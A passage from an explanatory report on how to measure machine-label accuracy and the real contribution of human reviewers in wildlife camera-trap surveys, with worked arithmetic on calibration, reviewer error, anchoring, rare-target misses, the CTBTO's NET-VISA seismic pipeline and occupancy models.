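The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of records in each. For the Ugandan videos, Magaldi and colleagues measured an error of 0.17. In most bands the labels were right more often than their scores implied, so a project that sent everything below 0.9 to a reviewer would have wasted some effort on correct labels. A project would most like to accept the highest-scoring labels without review, but the top band contained only six predictions, too few to show how far those scores can be trusted.

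High confidence scores alone are not evidence of accuracy. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes running a detector for British wildlife on its entire dataset, including the images used to train it. The average score in each of the 31 categories was between 0.95 and 0.99, and only 13 detections scored below 0.4. The paper warns that "a detector can be confidently wrong" and leaves the comparison with hand-labelled images for a separate test.

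#### Why one threshold doesn't fit every category

Scores can be well calibrated overall and badly wrong for a particular species. Suppose 1,000 labels score 0.9. Of these, 900 are deer labels, of which 855 are correct, and 100 are lynx labels, of which 45 are correct. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 labels are correct, which matches the score, but 55 of the 100 lynx labels are wrong.

In the garden test, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.95 improved the results for badgers but worsened them for hedgehogs. At 0.65, the original model's fox and hedgehog labels were all correct, but only a third of its badger labels were. The reported rates imply 18 badger labels, six of them correct. Raising the threshold to 0.95 kept those six and removed all but one of the false ones. It also cut the number of hedgehogs found from about 35 to 21 out of 177, with no gain in precision. Eight badgers are too few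 to set the exact threshold for that species.

The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each category. *A post‐processing framework for assessing BirdNET identification accuracy and community composition* (Thompson, Ducey and colleagues, 2025) did this for BirdNET, an open-source model that identifies birds in sound recordings. It used a regression to relate score to accuracy for each species, and chose each species' threshold from the results. In northeastern Vermont, the resulting mix of species was similar to what observers recorded in bird counts at the same sites.

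A team that uses its labelled sample to choose thresholds or retrain the model needs a fresh sample to measure the result. Otherwise it will choose settings that happen to suit those records and will underestimate the model's errors. The test also needs repeating, because the thresholds will not suit the data indefinitely. Precision falls where a species is scarcer, and *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* notes that backgrounds and the mix of species keep shifting even at a fixed site.

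### When the reference labels are wrong

Mistakes in the reference labels usually make the machine look worse than it is if they are unrelated to the machine's own mistakes, and the effect can be large. When *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* tested its alert system, 904 detections counted as false positives, 854 of them in places where the human labellers had marked nothing. Many of these turned out to be animals the labellers had missed or animals only partly in view. The reported precision was 0.887. If all 854 had been real animals, correctly identified, it would have been about 0.99. The true precision lies between the two, a range wide enough to change a decision about dropping review.

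Mistakes that the labellers and the machine share have the opposite effect and are harder to notice. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, trained classifiers on volunteers' labels for wildlife images from Kenya and tested them against an expert's labels. When the training set had many more images of some species than others, as real surveys do, the classifiers' mistakes came to resemble the volunteers'. Both tended to label Grévy's zebra as the more common plains zebra, and helmeted guineafowl as the more common vulturine guineafowl, but not the other way round. When the training set had equal numbers of each species, the classifiers confused each pair about equally in both directions.

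The study didn't measure the effect of also using volunteers' labels as the test, but arithmetic shows the danger. Suppose a test set contains 100 Grévy's zebras, and the machine labels 20 of them as plains zebras. The machine's true recall for Grévy's zebras is 80%, and its precision is 100% if it never labels a plains zebra as a Grévy's. Now suppose the volunteers also mislabel 20 of the 100.

| Which Grévy's zebras the volunteers mislabel | Measured recall | Measured precision |
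|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% |
| 20, unrelated to the machine's mistakes | 80% | 80% |
| The same 20 as the machine | 100% | 100% |

In the last row the machine looks perfect, but the survey undercounts an endangered species by a fifth. Real tests will usually fall somewhere between the last two rows, and a team can't use the agreement rate alone to tell where.

Some projects try to avoid bad reference labels by testing only on images where all the volunteers agreed. This creates another bias, because it removes the images that the machine is most likely to get wrong. Hockerts and colleagues found that the classifiers' accuracy fell as disagreement among the volunteers rose, and about a third of their expert-labelled test images fell outside the band with the least disagreement. In training, however, the classifiers did better on the expert's test when the researchers also included images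 whose labels only two-thirds of the volunteers had agreed on, probably because these images added difficult cases to the training set.

It is better to keep the difficult images and have them relabelled by specialists who can also look at the neighbouring frames. Teams often relabel only the images where the machine and the reference label disagree. Corrections can then only raise the machine's score or leave it unchanged, because nobody checks for mistakes that the two share. A random sample of the agreements needs checking too. If the zebra test also contained 900 plains zebras, and the volunteers and the machine had both mislabelled the same 20 Grévy's zebras as plains zebras, a random 300 of the agreed plains zebra labels would be expected to include six or seven of those mistakes.

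## Measuring what human reviewers add and what they get wrong

Reviewers of a classifier's output make mistakes, just like the people who supply reference labels. They miss some of the classifier's errors and occasionally change correct labels to wrong ones. Review improves a dataset only if reviewers correct more labels than they make wrong.

Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *f* the share of its wrong labels that reviewers fix, and *s* the share of its correct labels that they spoil. The error rate after review is then

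*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

The first term is the errors that survive review, and the second is the errors that reviewers introduce. If a reviewer replaces one wrong label with another, the record still counts as a surviving error. The table applies the formula to 10,000 records and two classifiers.

| | Machine wrong 5% of the time | Machine wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before review | 500 | 100 |
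| Wrong labels that reviewers fix | 400 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| Correct labels that reviewers spoil | 95 (1%) | 99 (1%) |
| Wrong labels after review | 195 | 139 |
| Error rate after review | 1.95% | 1.39% |

Review removes about three-fifths of the weaker classifier's errors, but after 10,000 checks of the better classifier's output, the team has 39 more errors than it started with.

Review reduces the number of errors only when *p* is above *s*/(*s* + *f*). This break-even point is about 1.2% for the reviewers in the first column and 1.6% for those in the second. As models improve, more projects will fall below it even if their reviewers work exactly as before, because a better model leaves fewer errors to fix and slightly more correct labels to spoil. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 records and reviewers fix 60% of its errors, they must spoil fewer than six in 10,000 correct labels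 for review to reduce errors.

One inexpensive remedy is to have a second person check only the labels that the first reviewer changed. In the right-hand column, that means 159 records. If the second person reverses 80% of the changes that made a correct label wrong and 5% of the changes that fixed a wrong one, about 63 wrong labels remain, fewer than the machine's original 100.

The formula counts every error equally. If the 60 labels that reviewers fix are for fishers and the 99 they spoil are for deer, review may still improve the survey. A team should therefore weight errors by their losses, as in the cost rule, and apply the formula to each category separately.

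### When people and AI do better together

Experiments on people working with AI give some idea of when a reviewer will help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

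The second average combines two opposite results. The combination of person and AI beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one experiment, where the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help, so the AI was more accurate without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. But an AI that is wrong 27% of the time leaves far more to correct than most working classifiers do, so we can infer little from these figures about how a reviewer would do with a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time.

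In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on newer experiments, all with generative AI. There was almost no overlap with their earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

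In the new data, when people were better than the AI, working with it no longer gave them a wide advantage over working alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

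According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, combining diagnoses from people and AI systems was more accurate than relying on medical professionals or AI alone. Across over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases, people and AI made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. Mistakes are less likely to cancel out in ordinary review, because the reviewer usually sees the machine's answer before forming an opinion.

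### How a suggested label sways the reviewer

People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much this affects labelling, using a preregistered experiment with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations.

The main test used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Paid online workers chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group saw only the text. Other groups also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either in a plain list, in a list marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form.

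Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, a majority chose 81–87%, and telling workers that the labels came from AI did not prevent the shift. When the form highlighted the suggestions, the workers unanimously chose 38% of them, compared with 8% when nobody had seen any. Agreement rose because the workers had all seen the same suggestions, yet researchers often take agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable labels.

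The shift was large enough to change a conclusion. Workers without suggestions found only four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which made reliance on data one of the more common motives. The suggestions also inflated GPT-4's score when its output was tested against the workers' labels. Schroeder and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 for the same output against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

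The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them. Some of the difference may be because workers who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. These workers felt more confident in their answers than those without suggestions.

The labels in this experiment are matters of judgement, so the shift doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The workers also weren't experts, and an ecologist who sees a clear picture of a deer labelled "lynx" has stronger grounds for disagreeing. Anchoring is probably strongest for blurred or ambiguous images, which are the ones many projects send to reviewers.

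In the formula, anchoring lowers both *f* and *s*, because a swayed reviewer changes fewer labels of either kind. At the extreme, reviewers approve every label, and the dataset is called "human-verified" even though nothing in it has changed. A 98% confirmation rate could therefore mean that the classifier is very good or that the reviewers are very passive. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence or some alternative labels might reduce anchoring, but they didn't test this. Hiding the machine's label until the reviewer has chosen one is more reliable, but the reviewer then has to label every record from scratch.

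### Why rare errors get past people

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people searching images in a laboratory became much more likely to miss a target as targets became rarer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that psychologists have since found the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

Detection rates can drop steeply when targets are very rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

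Animals were even rarer among the images that Ontario's filter rejected. A reviewer who searched all the rejects and found 27% of the 104 that showed wildlife would miss the other 76. An ecologist may well do better than a game player, especially because animals tend to appear in several frames in a row. Still, finding no animals in thousands of mostly blank images is only weak evidence that there are none.

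Reviewers who confirm labels are looking for a rare target, the wrong label. When a model's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, they are more likely to miss each remaining error. The second column of the table therefore assumed that reviewers would fix 60% of the errors instead of 80%, though the actual drop will depend on the task.

Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to counter the effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search worked in one study but not in another. Some misses happen because people press the "nothing here" key too quickly. In some experiments, people caught these misses when they could correct their last answer, so review software should at least have an undo key.

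Planting known targets among the ordinary images has worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among 12 shapes, most of them similar to an L. Only a tenth of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered through the session or in one block, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. The students also took about 8% longer to decide that a display was empty.

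In a second experiment, the students looked for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted displays. Planting deer in a stream of images may therefore do little to help a reviewer find fishers. Planting could also make people too ready to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes how a burst of common targets with feedback leads people to expect more targets afterwards and report them more readily. Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, but a team that plants records should still measure *s* as well as *f*.

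### Confirming the list and searching the raw data

Reviewers who only confirm a machine's labels cannot find events that the machine never reported. The International Data Centre in Vienna has a long record of how much a separate search adds. The centre belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors the world for nuclear explosions using stations that record vibrations in the ground and sound in the sea and air. The centre's analysts mostly examine earthquakes.

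A detection is a signal at one station, and an event is an earthquake, explosion or other source that explains detections at several stations. According to Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues (2023), software groups the detections into events and issues three automatic lists, one, four and six hours after the data arrive. Analysts then review the third list. The final bulletin takes about two days, which leaves time for human review, while ShakeAlert has to issue its alerts without it.

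The analysts also correct what is already on the list. In *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations*, Alamneh, Qorbani and colleagues counted the analysts' changes to detections from one group of seismic stations in 2023.

| Analysts' action | Detections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the type of seismic wave | 117,024 | 32.8% |
| Re-estimated the signal's direction and speed | 79,835 | 28.8% |
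| Added a detection that the software had missed | 73,937 | 20.7% |
| Moved the arrival time by more than two seconds | 72,875 | 26.3% |
| Attached an existing detection to an event | 68,569 | 19.2% |
| Removed a detection from an event | 30,603 | 14.2% |

The shares have different bases, so they can't be added together. They measure how much the analysts changed, not how often those changes were correct. In the abstract for the same poster, Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues (2025) write that the changes led analysts to reject several events altogether, because the detections were invalid or came from fewer than three stations.

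The analysts also search for events that aren't on the automatic list. Rambolamanana and colleagues found that analysts had added about 20% of the events in their bulletin by hand because the automatic list had missed them. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre*, put the share at 17–21%. Most of the added events were below magnitude 4, and missed events often came from regions with a lot of background noise. For comparison, the centre measured North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, at magnitude 4.1, and the automatic list did include it.

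A bulletin made only from the listed events would therefore have been about a fifth shorter, however carefully analysts had checked them. Searching for unlisted events is slower than confirming listed ones because analysts have no list of places to look. Analysts use tools that show when waves from a possible event should reach each station, and they inspect the raw signals, especially after large earthquakes.

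#### What NET-VISA changed

Global Association, the program that has long produced the automatic lists, dates from the 1990s. It divides the Earth's surface into a grid and tries combinations of detections that an event in each cell could explain. Its intended replacement, NET-VISA, searches for the set of events that best accounts for all the detections. It uses a statistical model of how often events occur in each place, how likely each station is to detect them, and how often stations produce false signals. Much of the model's information about the stations comes from the analysts' past bulletins.

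Since January 2018, the NET-VISA software has shown analysts further candidate events after they finish the main automatic list, so they only need to confirm some events that they would otherwise have had to find in the raw data. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, compared a 1,200-day period after this change with two earlier periods. The analysts' bulletin grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day on average, and the number of events found by scanning rose by 17.9%. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, but a rise in earthquakes is unlikely to explain the increase, because the main automatic list became slightly shorter over the same years.

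NET-VISA also found some events that the analysts had missed. In an early trial, two analysts re-examined three days of already reviewed data using 116 extra candidate events from the software. They judged 42 of the candidates to be real events that the original review had missed, although only six had enough good detections for the final bulletin. The automatic list's true recall was therefore probably lower than the 80% that a comparison with the analysts' bulletin implies.

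CTBTO (2026) reports that in 2025 a working group of the treaty's signatory states agreed that analysts would start their review from NET-VISA's list instead of the old program's. When the two programs ran side by side for 13 months from July 2018, NET-VISA's list included 86% of the events in the final bulletin, and the old program's list included 70%. More than half of the events on each list did not appear in the bulletin, either because analysts rejected them or because they didn't meet its criteria, so analysts still have many false events to remove.

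The version of NET-VISA the working group approved is trained on about ten years of data. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that experts had worried the earlier version, which retrained itself every week, might fail during training and interrupt operations. In a test on eight weeks of data, the change raised the share of the analysts' events that NET-VISA detected from 77% to 78%. Shashkin and colleagues also used a combined error measure in which one missed event counts about as much as ten false ones, because a missed event can do the centre far more harm.

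The new starting point should let analysts spend less time searching, but letting them search much less is risky. NET-VISA learns from the analysts' bulletins and the centre scores it against them, so the score does not count events that both tend to miss. Testing against an outside source avoids this. In a trial on 2013 data, the centre used events that other seismologists had confirmed and located to within five kilometres. NET-VISA found 93 that were in neither the old automatic list nor the analysts' bulletin, while the analysts found eight that neither program did.

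### How to measure the reviewers

If two people label the same random sample blind, as when making reference labels, the results also show how accurate people are without the machine, and so whether the project is more like the bird task or the hotel reviews. Suppose there are two possible labels and the two people disagree on 58 of 1,000 records. If they are equally accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, each is wrong about 3% of the time. If they share a misconception, the true error rate will be higher, because they will agree on the same wrong labels.

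Two people can also estimate how many animals a search misses. Suppose one finds 40 animals in a set of rejected images, the other finds 35, and 28 are the same animals. The second person found 28 of the first person's 40, or 70%. If the second person's 35 animals are also 70% of the total, there are about 50. Together the two found 47, so about three remain. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate of 50 is probably low, because animals that are hard for one person to see are usually hard for the other.

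The team can measure anchoring by showing the machine's label on a random half of the records and hiding it on the rest, as Schroeder and colleagues did with separate groups of workers. If reviewers agree with the machine much more often when they can see its label, the difference is due to seeing the label.

A team can measure *f* and *s* directly by planting records whose correct labels it already knows. Suppose it adds 200 wrong labels and 1,000 correct ones to the queue, and reviewers fix 120 of the wrong labels and spoil ten of the correct ones. Then *f* is 60%, plus or minus about seven percentage points, and *s* is 1%, with a range of 0.5% to 1.8%. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, that range for *s* puts the error rate after review between 0.9% and 2.2%, so the team can't tell whether review helps. With 5,000 correct labels, of which reviewers spoil 50, the range for the error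 rate narrows to 1.1–1.7%, and the team can conclude that review is doing harm. A good test therefore needs many more correct labels than wrong ones.

The planted errors should be real classifier errors from an earlier audit, because invented ones are often too obvious. Easy checks identify inattentive workers but don't detect anchoring. Schroeder and colleagues gave each worker two check questions on which earlier annotators had nearly all agreed. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks, and the rate did not differ significantly between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't, even though the suggestions had changed many of their other answers.

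Planting known targets also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, scattering 50 known targets among 250 ordinary displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and people became better at finding targets. A team that plants records for a one-week test will therefore probably overestimate its reviewers' performance in other weeks.

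Airport security avoids this problem by testing screeners continuously. Many countries require software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners immediately when they spot one. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard need further training. Copying this could add a lot of work to a wildlife survey. If 1% of its images contain the target species, raising that share to 25% would take about 32 planted images for every 100 real ones. Planting fewer would add less work but would probably help less. The team would also have to remove every planted image before analysing the data.

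Time per record is the easiest measure to collect, since review software can log how long each record stays open and whether the label changed. The team can use the log to calculate the cost of checking for the cost rule and to detect bulk approval. Combined with planted records, the log can also show when people review too quickly to catch errors. If people who spend under two seconds fix 20% of the planted errors and people who spend four seconds fix 70%, the fast reviews are worth little. The team should also time some labelling without suggestions. If confirming the machine's labels takes as long as labelling from scratch, as it did for the New York excerpts, the team could have independent labels for the same money.

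## Comparing conclusions with and without review in wildlife surveys

Reviewers can make a dataset's labels more accurate without changing the conclusions drawn from them. If a survey asks how widely moose occur and gets the same answer with and without review, the review didn't help answer that question, even if reviewers corrected thousands of labels. To test whether review changes the answer, a team can label the same images with and without human review, run the same analysis on both sets of labels, and compare the results. Because the images are the same, any difference comes from the labels rather than from the weather or camera placement.

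A team can usually compare conclusions with and without review by using a past season that people have already labelled. It first settles the pipeline, including the model version, the threshold and any rules for discarding images, and runs it without consulting the human labels. For each set of labels, the team then groups the images into the same weeks, uses the same environmental measurements and fits the same occupancy model. If the team adjusts the occupancy model after seeing odd results from the automated labels, it is no longer testing only the effect of the labels.

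The team should also decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. Suppose a park will close a road if lynx occupy fewer than 30% of its sites. Estimates of 52% with review and 47% without it lead to the same decision, but estimates of 32% and 27% lead to different ones, although the gap is five points in both cases.

Checking whether the margins of error overlap is a poor way to compare estimates made with and without review, because those margins mostly reflect the limited number of cameras, which both analyses share. With 30 cameras, estimates of 40% and 60% would have overlapping margins, even though changing the labels alone had raised the estimate by half. The team should instead calculate a margin of error for the difference itself. To do this, they draw a random selection of camera sites, allowing repeats, then refit both models and record the difference between the two estimates.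 Repeating this several hundred times shows how much the difference varies.

### The test in Washington, Montana and Guatemala

Thornton and colleagues used this paired design to test Google's SpeciesNet. As Ferguson reports, their images came from Washington State, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala. A careers website's summary of the research, AcademicJobs' *WSU's AI Revolution*, gives the numbers of images and cameras:

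| Study area | Images | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | about 1.8 million | 638 |
| Glacier National Park | about 1.7 million | 263 |
| Maya Biosphere Reserve | about 280,000 | 326 |

No person checked the labels, but automatic rules adjusted them. According to AcademicJobs, MegaDetector first found the animals and SpeciesNet labelled them. The rules then applied a threshold of 50%, 85% or 95%, replaced some species labels with broader groups, used range maps to restrict the possible species, and smoothed the labels across each sequence of images. A range map can rule out a jaguar label in Montana, for example, and smoothing can correct one odd label in a run of deer images. A project that uses the classifier's raw output may not get the same results.

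The researchers fitted occupancy models to the expert labels and to the automated ones. Ferguson reports that the results agreed in roughly 85–90% of cases, across measures such as where animals occur and which environmental factors influence them. *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), the journal's plain-language summary in The Applied Ecologist, adds that the automated analysis found many of the same relationships with environmental gradients such as elevation. AcademicJobs puts the average difference in occupancy at 0.03 to 0.07, even though about 20% of the labels were wrong.

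These figures are encouraging for a survey of common mammals, but they are easy to overinterpret. If a study examines how ten species respond to four environmental factors, it has 40 relationships to report, and at 85–90% agreement the two analyses would differ on four to six of them. Some differences will be harmless. When elevation barely affects a species, one analysis may find a slight positive effect and the other a slight negative one, and neither would influence a decision. The 83–97% agreement that AcademicJobs gives for the direction of effects should be compared with the 50% or so that two unrelated analyses would reach by chance. A team that repeats the test should therefore count agreement separately for the effects that the expert analysis found to be strong.

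The average difference in occupancy also matters more for species found at few sites. A difference of 0.05 is minor for a deer with an occupancy of 0.80, but it is half the value for a cat with an occupancy of 0.10.

#### The species that diverged or were missing

The two analyses agreed least for rare species and for species that are hard to tell apart. AcademicJobs cites the margay, a small spotted cat, as a difficult rare species, and bobcat and lynx as a difficult pair. It also mentions domestic goats that the AI misidentified as mountain goats. Yet it reports that the automated analysis accurately modelled the distributions of lynx and bobcat in Washington. This is possible because occupancy estimates can be accurate even when some images are misidentified.

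The comparison covered only mammals heavier than about a kilogram, so it left out most rodents and small marsupials and all birds and reptiles. Ferguson notes that these mammals are a small subset of the animals that cameras photograph, and that many other uses of the images still need human review.

The type of statistical model may also have helped the two analyses agree. AcademicJobs reports that the researchers used multi-species occupancy models, which estimate all the species together and pull the estimates for poorly recorded species towards the community average. If only a handful of images show margays, both margay estimates will lie fairly close to that average, so they can be similar even when the labels differ. A manager who plans to model one rare species alone would need to repeat the comparison with a single-species model.

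Dan Morris, a Google scientist who helped create SpeciesNet, is a co-author of the research. Developers have an interest in their tool's success and can choose pipeline settings that favor it, so tests by other people carry extra weight. His involvement doesn't invalidate the results, though, and a developer is well placed to run the software properly. In a test by someone else, *Which camera-trap images to review?* (Tabak, 2026) found that occupancy estimates from SpeciesNet's labels alone differed from those of a full review by an average of 0.06 to 0.12 where the model covered the local animals. However, it missed Canada lynx and nyala, an African antelope, and the average error in Malawi was 0.24.

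### Why a few false positives outweigh many misses

Occupancy models tolerate misses much better than false positives, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let *ψ* be the true share of sites that a species occupies, and *n* the number of recording periods. At an occupied site, the species is recorded in any one period with probability *d*. At an empty site, the classifier reports it by mistake with probability *q*. The share of sites with at least one record is then

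*ψ*[1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ] + (1 − *ψ*)[1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The first part counts the occupied sites where the species was detected at least once, and the second counts the empty sites with at least one false record.

Suppose there are 30 periods and *d*, the chance of recording the species at an occupied site in one period, is 20%. Only about 1 in 800 occupied sites would have no record. If the classifier then misses half of the detections, *d* falls to 10%, but 96% of occupied sites still have at least one record, and the model adjusts for the rest.

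If the classifier misses nothing but has a 1% chance of a false record in each period, an empty site appears empty in the data only if all 30 periods are free of false records. The chance of this is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so the other 26% of empty sites appear occupied.

| True occupancy | Sites with a record, no errors | Sites with a record, half of detections missed | Sites with a record, 1% false positives per period |
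|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 19% | 41% |
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 85% |

The same false-positive rate doubles the apparent range of the scarce species but adds only about five percentage points for the common one, because few sites lack the common species and could be wrongly counted as occupied. A paired comparison on common species can therefore show close agreement between results with and without review, even when the same pipeline gives badly wrong answers for scarce species.

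The standard occupancy model can't remove this error, and in the first row it adds a little to it. The falsely occupied sites typically have one record each, which makes the species look hard to detect and lowers the estimate of *d* from 20% to under 12%. With *d* that low, the species would probably also live at a few sites with no records, so the estimated occupancy rises to about 42%.

False positives also make changes in occupancy look smaller. If true occupancy fell from 40% to 20%, the share of sites with a record would fall only from 56% to 41%, so losing half the species' range would look like losing about a quarter.

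A classifier can look nearly perfect on single images and still have a false-positive rate of 1% per period, because each period can contain many images. If a camera takes 100 images of other animals in a week, a classifier that mislabels one in 10,000 of them as lynx has a 1% chance of recording a false lynx that week. At that rate, about 10% of empty sites would gain a false record over ten periods, and about 45% would over 60 periods.

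A stricter threshold is therefore often worthwhile. If it halved the true detections but removed nine-tenths of the false ones, the share of sites with a record of the scarce species would drop from 41% to 22%, close to the true 20%. Some models also correct for false positives, but they need extra information, such as a set of checked records.

#### When misses do matter

A high enough miss rate makes the occupancy estimate very uncertain. If a classifier misses 90% of a species' detections, *d* falls from 20% to 2%, and more than half of the occupied sites have no records after 30 periods. The model then has to estimate from sparse data how many of the blank sites are occupied.

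Misses also distort results when they are more common in some places than others. Suppose a survey lasts only five periods and the classifier misses half the animals in forest, where leaves hide them, but none in grassland. If *d* is again 20% before those misses, 67% of occupied grassland sites would have a record, compared with 41% of occupied forest sites. An ecologist who assumed detection was equally likely in both habitats would conclude that the animals prefer grassland. The model can account for this, but only if somebody thinks to let detection vary with habitat.

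### Surveys where the answers differed

*Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data* (Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues, 2021) is an early paired comparison with no human review, and one of the most careful. The team trained a classifier for 26 species or groups of Central African forest animals, then tested it on 23,868 images from 227 new camera stations in Gabon. The test images came from different places and camera models than the training images, so the classifier couldn't do well just by recognising familiar backgrounds. It agreed with the expert's label 77.6% of the time.

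More than a fifth of the unreviewed labels disagreed with the expert's, but both sets gave equivalent results for the number of species at each station and for the daily activity patterns of the four species tested. Occupancy matched for three of four species. These were only four of the 26, so the result shows that unreviewed labels can be good enough, but not how often they will be. Whytock and colleagues say their conclusion depends on adequate testing in an ecological context.

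Lonsinger, Dart and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring*, got a much less favourable result. They processed images of black-tailed jackrabbits, kit foxes and pronghorns in seven ways and compared each with a double review, in which two people labelled the images. Without review, a ready-made species classifier and a version further trained on images from the region both produced wrong occupancy estimates and wrong conclusions about how the animals used space, although both classified most images correctly.

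Accepting only labels with at least 95% confidence didn't consistently improve occupancy estimates. A higher threshold improves them only if it removes false records much faster than true ones.

A mixed approach did give reliable estimates. Software removed the empty images and one person labelled the rest, which reduced the effort by 97.7%. The occupancy formula suggests that this works because a filter for empty images can miss animals but can't label a jackrabbit as a kit fox. Its errors are mostly missed detections, which occupancy models tolerate, and the person labelling the remaining images prevents misidentifications. A project that can't get acceptable occupancy estimates from automatic species labels may still be able to automate most of the work.

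The classifiers in that comparison are several years old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But better accuracy on images wouldn't by itself show that human review is unnecessary, since high accuracy had not been enough before.

#### Volunteers against classifiers

Volunteers can also differ from experts. *Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025) compared volunteers and two AI classifiers on 51,588 expert-labelled images and fitted occupancy models to the results. It also used simulations to test how precision and recall each affected the estimates. Simulations complement a paired comparison because the researcher sets the true occupancy and doesn't have to assume that the experts' labels are right.

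The AI was far faster, but volunteers could reduce classification errors. Santoro and colleagues warn that low precision and poor recall can substantially bias occupancy estimates, especially for rare or nocturnal species. They recommend improving precision and including label uncertainty in the analysis. Poor recall matters less in the calculation with 30 periods because that calculation describes favourable conditions, in which the classifier misses animals at random and the survey is long enough to make up for the misses.

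#### Species lists and activity patterns

Other quantities have no repeated visits to offset labeling errors. To count the species at a camera station, an ecologist lists every species with at least one record, so a single false label can add a species. A strict threshold removes false species but also removes real ones that passed the camera only once. In Gabon, discarding uncertain labels improved the estimates of activity and occupancy but not the species counts. *Developing custom computer vision models with Njobvu‐AI*, which describes a platform for training classifiers, instead reports that automated labels tended to give too many species and that the bias approached zero only at high thresholds. A team therefore can't assume the best threshold for occupancy will also suit a species list.

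Estimates of when a species is active over a 24-hour day can be distorted if the classifier mistakes a more common species for it. Suppose a survey has 20 night-time images of a rare civet and 2,000 daytime images of a small antelope. If the classifier labels 1% of the antelope images as civets, half of the civet records will come from daytime, and a nocturnal animal will appear to be active day and night. The antelope's own activity pattern will hardly change.

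Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, examined species counts, occupancy and activity together. Errors in occupancy and activity estimates were greatest for rare species and species that look alike. The quality and quantity of the training data affected the ecological results, while model architecture mattered little. If a team's paired comparison fails, collecting more and cleaner training images of the species whose results diverged is therefore more promising than trying other architectures.

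### Estimating how many animals there are

Labels must meet different requirements when they are used to estimate abundance. *Confidence Thresholds* describes a paired comparison on King Island, off Tasmania, where overabundant wallabies can damage native vegetation. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise Bennett's wallabies and their smaller relatives, Tasmanian pademelons, as a single category, then used it to analyse seven weeks of images from 33 cameras. Three people spent about two weeks checking the labels and adding the animals the classifier had missed.

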